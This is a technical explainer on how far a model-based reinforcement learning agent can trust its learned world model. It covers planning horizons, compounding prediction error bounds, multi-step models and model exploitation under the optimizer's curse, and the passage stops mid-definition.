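# How far ahead an agent should trust its own learned world model

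## What it means for an agent to plan with a learned model

An agent plans with a learned model when it uses a predictor fitted to past experience to work out where several courses of action would lead, then takes the one with the best predicted outcome. Machine learning researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. In model-free methods, an agent learns directly which actions work well, without predicting how its surroundings will change.

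*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of planning with a model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before taking them. Richard Sutton's Dyna programs of 1990 and 1991 turned this idea into an algorithm that learns a model, plans and acts in a single loop.

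An agent is a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task, and its environment is whatever it acts on, real or simulated. The state is the environment's full configuration at one moment, such as the position and velocity of every object. The agent usually receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which leaves part of the state hidden. A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it has observed into an action. A reward is a number that scores each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that control engineers describe the same set-up differently, writing x for the state and u for the action, and minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward.

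A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Some people use the term differently, and the Shanghai team sees no consensus on what a world model is, but this narrow definition is the useful one for planning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a world model from other predictors by three properties: its predictions depend on the action, it can run for many steps, and something downstream uses the results to make decisions. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) accordingly excludes systems that only generate plausible video. A world model also doesn't have to predict images. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), it is a language model that takes the history of a text-based environment, the current description and the action just taken, and predicts the next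 description.

To predict more than one step ahead, the agent feeds the model's output back in as input, producing a sequence of predicted states called a rollout. From the second step onward, each prediction is based on an earlier prediction, which is where most problems begin. The one-step error is the difference between the predicted next state and the actual one, measured as a distance between states or, for a model that outputs probabilities, between distributions.

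### Once around the loop

The navigation system in *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), built for small simulated worlds, is a good example because every stage is explicit. The agent receives an image of its surroundings and an image of the goal, and a learned encoder compresses each into a list of numbers. A planner then proposes many candidate sequences of actions. For each candidate, the world model predicts the situation after the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the situation after the next, and so on to the end of the sequence. Another learned function scores each candidate by estimating how far the predicted situations are from the goal.

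The planner searches for a good action sequence using the cross-entropy method. It keeps the best-scoring sequences from the first batch, draws new ones that resemble them, scores those, and repeats. This search happens entirely inside the model, before the agent acts in the environment. The agent then carries out a single action, takes a new image, and plans again, until it reaches the goal or its action limit.

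Planning a finite number of steps, executing the first action, observing the result and planning again is called model predictive control (MPC). It also works on physical hardware. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot performs manipulation tasks using MPC with a world model trained on internet video and then on a small amount of robot data.

A model that predicts better does not always make the agent plan better. In one of the two environments that Yan and colleagues tested, training loss kept falling as training compute increased, but navigation got worse at the top of the compute range. The function that scores predicted states against the goal accounted for part of this mismatch. Planning depends on ranking plans correctly, and average prediction accuracy is only a proxy for that.

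### A system with one number in it

Real world models have millions of parameters, so it helps to have one that fits on a line. Take a system whose state is a single number x, which changes at every step according to

x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w

Here x⁺ is the next state and u is the agent's action. For example, x could be a vehicle's offset from the centre line of its lane, and u the steering correction. The vehicle must stay in the lane, so |x| ≤ 1. Steering has limited force, so |u| ≤ 0.4. The factor 1.1 makes the system unstable because, without steering, any offset grows by a tenth at each step.

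The last term, w, stands for everything the model gets wrong. The agent does not know w, so its world model omits it and is just x⁺ = 1.1x + u. The one-step error is therefore exactly |w|. The agent knows at most that |w| ≤ 0.1, and the lane reaches one unit to either side. The arithmetic is the same whether the error comes from a crosswind or from a coefficient that training got slightly wrong.

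### Four quantities that share a name

People use "horizon" to mean at least four different things, and much of the confusion about how far agents should look ahead comes from switching between these meanings.

The planning horizon, H, is the number of future steps the agent considers when it chooses an action. The execution horizon is the number of planned actions it carries out before it observes and plans again. The designer chooses how much the two differ. Yan and colleagues' agent scores whole sequences of actions but executes only one action before it plans again. The planner in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) plans 25 elementary actions ahead and executes all 25 before it plans again.

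The task horizon is the number of steps the task takes. The agent may never plan nearly that far ahead.

The effective horizon comes from discounting. Most reinforcement learning agents do not count all rewards equally: they multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For γ below 1 the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the agent behaves roughly as though it cared about that many steps. Murphy's example is γ = 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second, which comes to 20 steps, or two seconds. He also gives another reading of the same number, in which the agent assumes a probability of 1−γ that everything ends at the next step. (Robotics papers sometimes use "effective horizon" for the number of separate decisions in a task, which is a different quantity.)

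The task horizon and the effective horizon can differ greatly within one project. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent named Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, so the task horizon is about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or less than 17 seconds at 20 actions a second. At the start of the game, the reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away would be multiplied by roughly 5 × 10⁻³², which is effectively zero. The agent can still find diamonds because its designers split the job into intermediate tasks, each with its own reward, and prompt it with each task in order.

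### Executing blind, and looking again

An agent executes a plan open-loop when it carries out the planned actions without using any new observations. It replans, or closes the loop, when it uses each new observation to decide what to do next.

Suppose the agent starts at x = 0.5 and plans eight steps. Its plan is to apply u = −0.4, which should bring x to 0.15, then u = −0.165, which should bring it to 0, and then not to steer. If the real w is +0.1 at every step and the agent executes the plan without checking x along the way, x goes to 0.25, then 0.21, then 0.33, and keeps climbing. It reaches 0.95 at the seventh step and leaves the lane at the eighth, when the agent had predicted it would be at 0, the centre of the lane.

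If the agent measures x after every step, it finds x = 0.25 where it expected 0.15, and it corrects with u = −0.275, which brings x to 0.1. From then on it applies u = −0.11 at each step, and x stays at 0.1. The model's error is as large as before. The only difference is that a measurement replaces each prediction after one step.

Agents execute several actions before replanning mostly because observing and computing take time. *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies* (2026) concerns robot policies built on large vision-language networks, which output a batch of future actions at once. Querying such a network at every control step causes prohibitive delays and makes the motors chatter, while executing a whole batch without new observations lets tracking errors compound. The usual compromise is to execute the first part of the batch and discard the rest.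 In *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026), a small added network sets the length of that first part at each decision. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes smoothness as another common argument for executing more actions before replanning, since successive batches may not line up and fewer joins mean fewer jerks.

Even with replanning, an ordinary MPC planner compares fixed sequences of actions, so it ignores what the agent will observe before later moves. In Murphy's example, an agent can go down for a certain total of 20, or go up and land with equal chance in one of two places. The right second move is up in one place and down in the other. The right move earns 30 and the wrong one earns nothing. Either fixed sequence that begins with "up" has an expected value of 15, so the planner goes down and gets 20. A planner that accounted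 for being able to look before its second move would go up and get 30 every time. Replanning after the first step doesn't help, because the agent has already gone down.

### What happens after the last planned step

A planner that stops at H steps has to put some value on the position it ends up in. If it puts none, it ignores everything later: with H = 10 it will never start a detour that pays off at step 12. The standard remedy is a terminal value function, an estimate of all the reward that will follow the last planned step. Writing r(k) for the predicted reward k steps from now and s(H) for the predicted state at the end, the planner looks for the actions that maximise the expected value of

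r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H−1) + γ^H·V(s(H))

where V is the terminal value function. Chess players do this when they calculate a few moves and then judge the position by eye. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, does it with a neural network that scores the positions where its search stops.

If the value estimate V were perfect, the agent would only need to plan one step ahead, provided the model got that step right. Without V, the planning horizon H has to cover everything that matters. Working systems fall between these extremes, and V is typically learned as well, with errors of its own. Shortening the planning horizon therefore shifts some of the agent's trust from the world model to the value estimate.

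### Two uses for the same model

So far the agent has used the model to choose its next action on the spot, which researchers call decision-time planning. The alternative is background planning, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as an agent improving itself with the model while it is not interacting with the real environment. The model generates simulated experience, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on it. When the agent has to act, it follows that policy without further planning.

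Dreamer 4 is one such agent. Its policy learned from rollouts of a world model trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it obtained an iron pickaxe, a late milestone on the way to diamonds, in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%, making it the first agent to get diamonds from recorded data alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the earlier DreamerV3, which imagines trajectories of 16 steps. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so it uses a learned value function to estimate rewards beyond the imagined trajectory. When it acts, it samples from its policy without lookahead.

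Murphy notes that decision-time planning is slow, but that it lets the designer train the model without rewards and choose the objective afterwards. Background planning lets the agent act quickly, but during training the policy may reach states for which the model has no data and learn the wrong thing from unreliable predictions there. Alver and Precup (2022) compared the two in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and found that background planning did better in the classical versions of both methods, while decision-time planning could match or beat it in the modern versions.

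### Why there is no single number

How many steps ahead an agent should trust its model depends on more than the model, so no single number is right for every case. In the lane example, a one-step error of 0.1 is harmless to an agent that looks after every step but ruinous to one that executes eight steps without looking. If the factor of 1.1 were 0.9, offsets would shrink on their own, and even an agent that never looked again would stay in its lane. The best horizon also varies in experiments. In *UniJEPA* (2026), lengthening the planning horizon from 2 steps to 5 raised success from 68.4% to 75.8%, while going on to 10 added little and halved the speed. *LeWorldModel* (2026) lists the restriction to short planning horizons among its method's limitations. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot policy that predicts batches of actions for handling moving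 objects. The best batch length was about one second of motion on both simulated benchmarks, but the best execution horizon on a real conveyor belt was 5 steps for one training snapshot of the policy and 15 for a later one. The later snapshot barely moved at the start of each batch, so when it replanned too soon, it saw nearly the same scene, predicted the same slow start and never picked up speed.

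## How small prediction errors grow over many steps

After the first step of a rollout, every prediction starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Each step adds a new error and also enlarges or shrinks the errors from earlier steps. Over a long rollout, the growth of earlier errors matters more than the new errors added at each step.

### The bound for H steps

The Lipschitz constant L of a model is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If L is 1.5, two states that are 0.2 apart lead to next states at most 0.3 apart.

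Write ε for the largest one-step error, and e(k) for the distance between the predicted state and the real state after k steps. The rollout starts from the real state, so e(0) = 0. To find out what one more step does, bring in a third state: the one the model would predict from the real state at step k. It lies at most L·e(k) from the rollout's next prediction, because the same model produced both from states that were e(k) apart. It lies at most ε from the real next state, because it is an ordinary one-step prediction from a real state. Adding the two distances gives

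e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε

Starting from zero, the bound is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

where the last form needs L ≠ 1.

If L is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones arrive, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. If L is 1, the errors add up to Hε. If L is above 1, the total grows exponentially with H, and the earliest errors contribute the most because the remaining steps multiply the first one by L^(H−1).

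Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for environments with randomness, where a prediction is a probability distribution. They measured error with the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They show why the choice of metric matters with an example in which the environment shifts a state left or right at random by some amount, and the model does the same by a slightly different amount. The Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two amounts, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure, is infinite unless the amounts match exactly.

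The same proof works if the third state comes from running the real environment from the predicted state, so L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. This is a reason to make a learned model smooth, provided that doing so doesn't raise its one-step error too much. Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is tight for linear models without randomness.

### The lane again, without feedback

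In the lane example, x⁺ = 1.1x + u + w, the stretching factor is 1.1 and the one-step error is at most 0.1. An agent that carries out a fixed plan applies the same u in reality as in its rollout, so steering cancels out of the difference between them. The factor L − 1 in the bound is also 0.1, which cancels ε and leaves

e(N) ≤ 1.1^N − 1

The bound on the error is 0.61 after 5 steps, 1.59 after 10 and 5.73 after 20, in a lane that extends 1 unit to either side. The error equals the bound when w is +0.1 at every step, as it was for the vehicle that left its lane at the eighth step.

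A constant push in one direction is the worst case. If w is instead +0.1 or −0.1 at random at each step, the errors partly cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.52 after 10 steps and 1.45 after 20. This error still eventually grows by about 10% per step, so the cancellation delays large errors but doesn't prevent them.

Turning the bound around gives the number of steps for which the error must stay below a tolerance E. For L above 1, these are the values of H that satisfy

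H < ln(1 + E(L − 1)/ε) / ln L

Accuracy enters through a logarithm. The table lists the number of steps for which the error is certain to stay below 1.

| Largest one-step error | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.01 | no limit | 99 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.001 | no limit | 999 | 48 | 9 |

With L = 1, a model that is ten times more accurate supports rollouts about ten times longer. In an unstable system with L = 1.1, the first tenfold improvement in the table adds 18 steps and the second adds 23, so a model 100 times more accurate extends the lane agent's reliable rollout from 7 steps to 48. That improvement may take far more data and computing power. With L = 2, each tenfold improvement adds only three steps.

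Chaotic systems, such as the weather, have the same logarithmic limit. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ, so e^λ corresponds to L. A simple example is the rule "take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part". An initial error of a thousandth grows to the size of the whole interval in about 10 steps, and an error of a millionth in about 20. Asadi and colleagues cite the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1972 work as an early observation of compounding error outside reinforcement learning.

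The analogy has limits. L is the most that any single step can stretch an error, while λ is a long-run average over states, and a chaotic system can stretch errors strongly in some states and shrink them in others. A chaotic system also stays within a bounded region, so its prediction error stops growing once the forecast is no better than a state drawn at random from the system's past. The lane vehicle is unstable but not chaotic, and its error has no such limit.

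### Systems that no single factor describes

With several interacting variables, one number can badly misjudge the growth of errors. Take a system with two of them:

x⁺ = 0.9x + y  and  y⁺ = 0.9y

Both eigenvalues, which are the system's long-run growth factors, are 0.9, so any single error eventually dies out. But an error in y also feeds into x, and an error of 0.1 in y causes an error of 0.39 in x nine steps later. If the model is off by 0.1 in y at every step, the error in x climbs towards 10. In a system with one variable and a growth factor of 0.9, the error would never exceed 1.

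The Lipschitz bound, by contrast, greatly overestimates the error. One step can stretch an error by a factor of at most about 1.53, so if the model is off by 0.1 in y at each step, the bound allows an error of more than 900 after 20 steps. The actual error is about 6.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both mistakes by keeping the whole matrix. It studies latent world models, which predict a compressed representation of the observation instead of the observation itself. If A is the matrix that carries the representation from one step to the next, errors follow e(k+1) = A·e(k) + ε(k), and the amplification over H steps is at most the sum of the sizes of I, A, A², and so on up to A^(H−1). In a stable system whose variables barely feed into one another, this sum is at most about H. In a stable but "non-normal" system, like the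 pair above, it can grow faster than H for a while.

Their analysis also drops the assumption that one-step error has a fixed size. A model is most accurate near its training data, so they let the error grow in proportion to the distance from that data. A rollout that drifts away from familiar states then amplifies larger errors. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell described this mechanism in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (2015). A model's mistakes change the inputs to its later predictions, so those inputs no longer match the ones it was trained on.

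This makes ε hard to measure. A test on held-out data gives the average error on states like those in the data, but the bound depends on the largest error on the states a rollout visits. When You et al. trained the same kind of model from different random seeds and used each for MPC, success rates varied by fourteen percentage points. One-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with success rate.

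### From wrong states to wrong returns

A planner compares predicted rewards, so it can tolerate a wrongly predicted state if the predicted reward is still correct. The simulation lemma bounds the error in the predicted return, the discounted total of rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 work on exploration.

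Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's reward predictions are off by at most ε_R. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model moves 1% of the probability from one state to another, two probabilities change by 0.01 each and ε_T is 0.02. The share of probability that the model misplaces is therefore ε_T/2. For any fixed policy, if V is the real return and V̂ the return in the model, then

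|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The first term adds the reward error once for each step of the effective horizon. The second grows with roughly the square of the effective horizon, because a wrong transition at any step can make the predicted rewards at all later steps wrong.

This bound soon becomes useless. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If a model predicts rewards perfectly but misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the bound on its error is 99. At 5%, the bound is 495, nearly five times the largest possible error.

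Lobel and Parr found the cause in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of the total probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. The rest can change the reward at that step by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

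|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the two models above, the bound falls from 99 to about 50 and from 495 to about 83.

This bound cannot be tightened in general, because a two-state example attains it. In the real environment, the agent stays in the first state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, the agent has a probability of ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of leaving the first state, the real return is 100 and the model's is about 50. This chance of leaving has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

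The lemma compares one policy's performance in the model and in the real environment, but an agent has to choose among policies. If it finds the best policy for the model and uses it in the real environment, it loses at most twice the lemma's bound compared with the best policy for that environment. The factor of two covers the case where the model's estimate is too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks.

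L does not appear in the lemma, which treats misplaced probability as a complete miss however close the predicted state is to the real one. That suits a board game, where neighbouring positions may have nothing in common, but it does not suit the lane. Without randomness, even a slightly wrong prediction puts all its probability on the wrong point, so ε_T takes its maximum value of 2 and the bound allows almost any error.

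Asadi and colleagues give a different bound for cases where distance does matter. If a change of one unit in the state changes the reward by at most K, the error in the return is at most γKε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)). They state the bound for L below ½, but the sum it comes from converges whenever γL is below 1, meaning that discounting shrinks future rewards faster than the system magnifies errors. For the lane, this requires γ below about 0.91, or an effective horizon of less than 11 steps.

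### What happens in experiments

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how much error growth depends on the system itself. They simulated linear systems of three coupled variables and set all the eigenvalues to a chosen value. They trained neural networks to predict one step ahead from 100 recorded trajectories with random actions, then rolled the networks out on new trajectories.

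In stable systems, the error settled at a steady level after a few steps instead of compounding, as the theory predicts for errors that fade. Accuracy fell quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 the error diverged too fast to plot practically. When the eigenvalues were below 0.25, further stability made little difference.

They also tested models on three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor and a reaching arm. The size and shape of the error curves varied widely, and no type of model was best on all three. The system's dynamics affected the errors more than choices such as the network's output format or the scaling of its inputs. A rollout length that worked for one robot may therefore fail on another, even with the same training method.

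Recent image-based world models still lose accuracy over long rollouts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests DINO-WM, a world model built on pretrained visual features, on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Planning with DINO-WM succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 steps away, 55% at 50 steps, and 17% at 75 steps. Compounding error may not explain the whole drop, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the distance to the goal, which makes good plans harder to find.

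### Training on more than the next step

A model trained only to predict the next state isn't directly trained on how its errors develop over several steps. One remedy is to run the same one-step model for several steps on its own predictions during training and add up the errors in the loss. Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with different weights on near and far predictions. On a cart-and-pole task, putting weight on the second step made the first prediction worse and later ones better. Weights that decayed exponentially with the number of steps ahead worked best. The gains were largest when the data were noisy, and Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, also found the loss particularly useful with noisy observations.

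A direct multi-step model avoids the feedback loop by predicting the final state from the current state and a whole sequence of actions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* and reported that it led to better choices of action than a one-step model. Control engineers also use such predictors in robust MPC.

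The drawback of predicting a distant step directly is that the model skips the steps in between. Benechehab and colleagues found that models trained to jump up to 100 steps were better at long range than repeated one-step predictions, but they could not plan with these models directly because the models did not give the rewards along the way. Such models can also miss constraint violations. A model that predicts only the eighth position of the lane vehicle may correctly put it back in the centre but miss that it left the lane at the fifth.

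Whether direct prediction is more accurate depends on how much of the state the agent can see. *Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared one-step and direct models of linear systems. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added one-step models trained on a multi-step loss to the comparison.

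When the agent observes the full state, the ordinary one-step model performs best. It has few parameters to learn, and each training target contains the noise of just one step. A direct model needs a separate set of parameters for every step of the horizon, and its more distant targets contain the noise of many steps. For all three models, the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, but the direct model's error stays larger, and its disadvantage grows with the horizon. The error of the one-step model trained with a multi-step loss falls between the other two.

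When part of the state is hidden, the order reverses. A one-step model that uses only the latest observation rests on the false assumption that this observation contains everything relevant to the future, and no amount of data corrects it. Somalwar and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-variable system as above, plus some random noise, where the agent gets only a noisy measurement of x. Both real growth factors are 0.9, but the best-fitting one-step model multiplies each measurement by 0.99. After 100 steps, its rollout still retains 37% of the initial reading, while the real system retains almost nothing of its initial state. A model trained directly on the 100-step outcome would learn to give the initial reading almost no weight.

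The researchers also used the models for model predictive control (MPC) with a planning horizon of 20. In one partly hidden system, only the direct model produced a controller that stabilized the real system. With the full state visible, the one-step model trained on a multi-step loss predicted better than the direct model, but its control cost improved more slowly with more data. So even in a linear system, ranking models by prediction error can give the wrong order for control. Simulations of a small nonlinear system, with horizons of 5 to 25 steps, produced the same two rankings of prediction error as the linear theory.

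No model can remove errors caused by future disturbances. If w in the lane example comes from gusts of wind, a perfect 20-step predictor can still be wrong by 5.73, because the gusts have not happened yet. Direct prediction can help only with the part of w that comes from the model's own mistakes.

### Fewer and longer jumps

A compromise is to predict several steps at a time and feed those longer predictions back in. Suppose each jump covers k steps, has an error of at most ε(k) and stretches earlier errors by L^k. After H steps, or H/k jumps, the error is at most

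ε(k)·(L^H − 1)/(L^k − 1)

This improves on the one-step bound only if the model learns the k-step prediction well enough that ε(k) is smaller than the error k single steps would accumulate. In the lane, a five-step jump must be accurate to within 0.61 to be worth making.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares two models trained on recordings of real robot arms. The low-level model predicts one short step at a time. The high-level model predicts across segments of varying length, using a "macro-action", a compressed summary of all the movements in a segment. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 repeated predictions with the low-level model and one with the high-level model. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds.

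The planner uses each model at the range where it does better. It uses the high-level model to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal, takes the first state that model predicts as a subgoal, and then uses the low-level model to find the movements that reach the subgoal. On Push-T, this raised success from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away, but only from 84% to 89% for goals 25 steps away, where one-step rollouts still worked well.

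The extra accuracy accounts for only part of this gain, since searching over a few macro-actions is also easier than searching over dozens of movements. Compounding error explains even less of a separate result with a real robot arm, where success at picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere rose from 0% to 70%. The single-level planner failed at this task because the arm must first move away from its goal, which lowers the score when a planner rates states by their closeness to the goal.

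In *Beyond the Next Step*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to make jumps of different lengths. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It receives the current state followed by any number of actions, and predicts the state after the last action. Training on all lengths from the start was unstable, so they began with single steps and raised the maximum length in stages, while still training on the shorter lengths.

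The planner can then divide its horizon in any way, such as into equal jumps, jumps of random length, or long jumps that get shorter near the end, where precision matters most. Across the test tasks, performance was 13% better on average than with LeWorldModel, which has to repeat one-step predictions. The largest gains came on tasks that needed extended planning. The right jump length still depends on the task, and Du and colleagues recommend short jumps, even single steps, for fine control.

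### Predicting many steps in text

The same problem arises when the world model is a language model and the state is a written description. If one predicted description wrongly puts a key in the agent's pocket, the model bases its next prediction on the agent having the key. It may then predict that the agent opens a locked door and ends up in the wrong room. The error can spread this way even though there is no distance by which to measure its growth.

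*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to predict the outcome of several actions. The recursive method calls the model once per action and feeds each predicted description into the next call. The direct method gives the model all the actions and asks only for the final state. In the paper's own method, the model reads all the actions and writes a short list of changes for each one, such as facts to add, update or delete. Ordinary code then applies the changes to the initial description. Facts that no action touches stay the same because the model never has to write them out again.

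Code can reconstruct the description after any action, which recovers the intermediate states that direct prediction skips. Training can therefore reward the model for accurately predicting those states as well as the final one.

The researchers tested the method on simulated science tasks, text adventure games and a business simulation. They held the final observation fixed and varied only how many steps before it the prediction began, so that longer predictions wouldn't seem worse just because they had harder targets. Ten steps ahead, the method scored 12.3% higher on the science tasks, and 9.3% higher on the business simulation, than the best alternative that worked from the raw history. On the adventure games, its error was nearly 30% lower. It was also the only method whose predictions changed to a statistically significant degree when the planned actions changed. A planner needs this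 because it can't choose between plans if the model predicts much the same future for all of them.

In a more direct test of compounding, Wang and colleagues inserted a made-up fact into the model's description of the current state. The false fact persisted through recursive prediction, but its effect weakened over the horizon when the model wrote all the changes in one pass. Errors can still spread within a single pass, because a language model writes one word after another, and a mistake in the changes for the first action is part of the text it uses to write the changes for the second.

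## How searching for the best plan selects for the model's mistakes

The error bounds so far apply to a plan or policy chosen in advance. A planner instead scores hundreds of candidate plans with the world model and keeps the best-scoring one. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and the planner can't tell which from the score alone. Researchers call it model exploitation when an agent settles on a plan or policy that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. Picking the highest score is enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't designed to seek out the model's errors.

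### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

Their simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 10 options the average disappointment is 1.54, and with 300 it is about 2.9.

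*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Call the chosen option C and the truly best option B. C's estimate is at least as high as B's, because C had the highest estimate. C's true value is at most B's, because B is the best. So C's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so if the estimates are unbiased, B's error averages zero and C's must average zero or more.

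The optimizer's curse weakens when the options clearly differ in value, because errors then seldom change the choice. It weakens less than Smith and Winkler first thought, though. They originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces that number to a mistake in their simulation and raises it to 0.54. Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse, because they move every estimate together.

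If the model is equally unreliable about every plan, the plan with the highest score is still the best bet, though the agent will tend to overestimate its value. Searching can lead to a bad choice when the model is less reliable about some plans than others. Suppose the model correctly values one familiar plan at 1, but its estimates for 10 unfamiliar plans, all worth 0, have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one unfamiliar plan scores above 1 is 82%, in which case the agent chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets 0 instead of 1. With only 2 unfamiliar plans the chance is 29%, and with 100 it is almost 100%. More searching leads to worse results here, even though each estimate is unbiased.

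Smith and Winkler suggest combining each estimate with what one expected before making it, and giving noisier estimates less weight. This removes the optimizer's curse if the probabilities used in the calculation are right, but Ben-Haim asks where anyone would get them. A planner would need to know how wrong its model is about plans unlike any in the training data.

### Why a low average error is little protection

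Suppose a model scores 99 plans in 100 exactly right and wrongly gives the hundredth a perfect score. Its average error is small, but a planner that tries 300 random plans has a 95% chance of including at least one misscored plan, which it will then prefer to any correctly scored plan that is less than perfect. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about policies learned from recorded data, where an optimizer can exploit a model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data.

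The search also tends to move away from the model's training data. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for self-driving cars in *SAFER*. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of late braking or failed attempts to overtake, so a world model trained on them has little basis for predicting what happens after such mistakes. To improve much on the recorded drivers, the planner has to consider less familiar manoeuvres. It then finds some plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly, and it favours those that the model predicts will turn out better than they would.

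Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, traced one such search on Push-T, a block-pushing task. The planner tried to minimise the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, measured in the model's compressed representation. An expert's actions gave a predicted distance of 4.75. The search reduced it to 4.40 with a plan whose largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The predicted distance improved as the actions moved away from the demonstrated ones. This trace alone doesn't prove that the plan was bad, since a plan can differ from the expert's and still work.

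Average error can also make a model look worse for planning than it is, because some errors do no harm. If a model adds the same error to every candidate's score, it still ranks them correctly, however large the error is. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) separated the errors that can change a planner's choice from those that can't. At each starting state, they drew 128 candidates from the planner's final batch and ran them all in a simulator to compare each prediction with the actual outcome.

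Further training lowered the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, by up to 23%, but significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, one recipe cut the error by 23% and changed 80% of the choices, but only 13% improved and 16% got worse. How often the model ranked two candidate plans correctly was a much better guide to whether its choices had improved than its prediction error was.

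Lu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. More candidates kept producing better choices when they chose by real outcomes, but the improvement levelled off when they chose by the model's predictions. Most plans in the final batch of a search are nearly tied, and the optimizer's curse is strongest when plans are nearly tied.

### When the model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by rankings alone. Write J(π) for the real return of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

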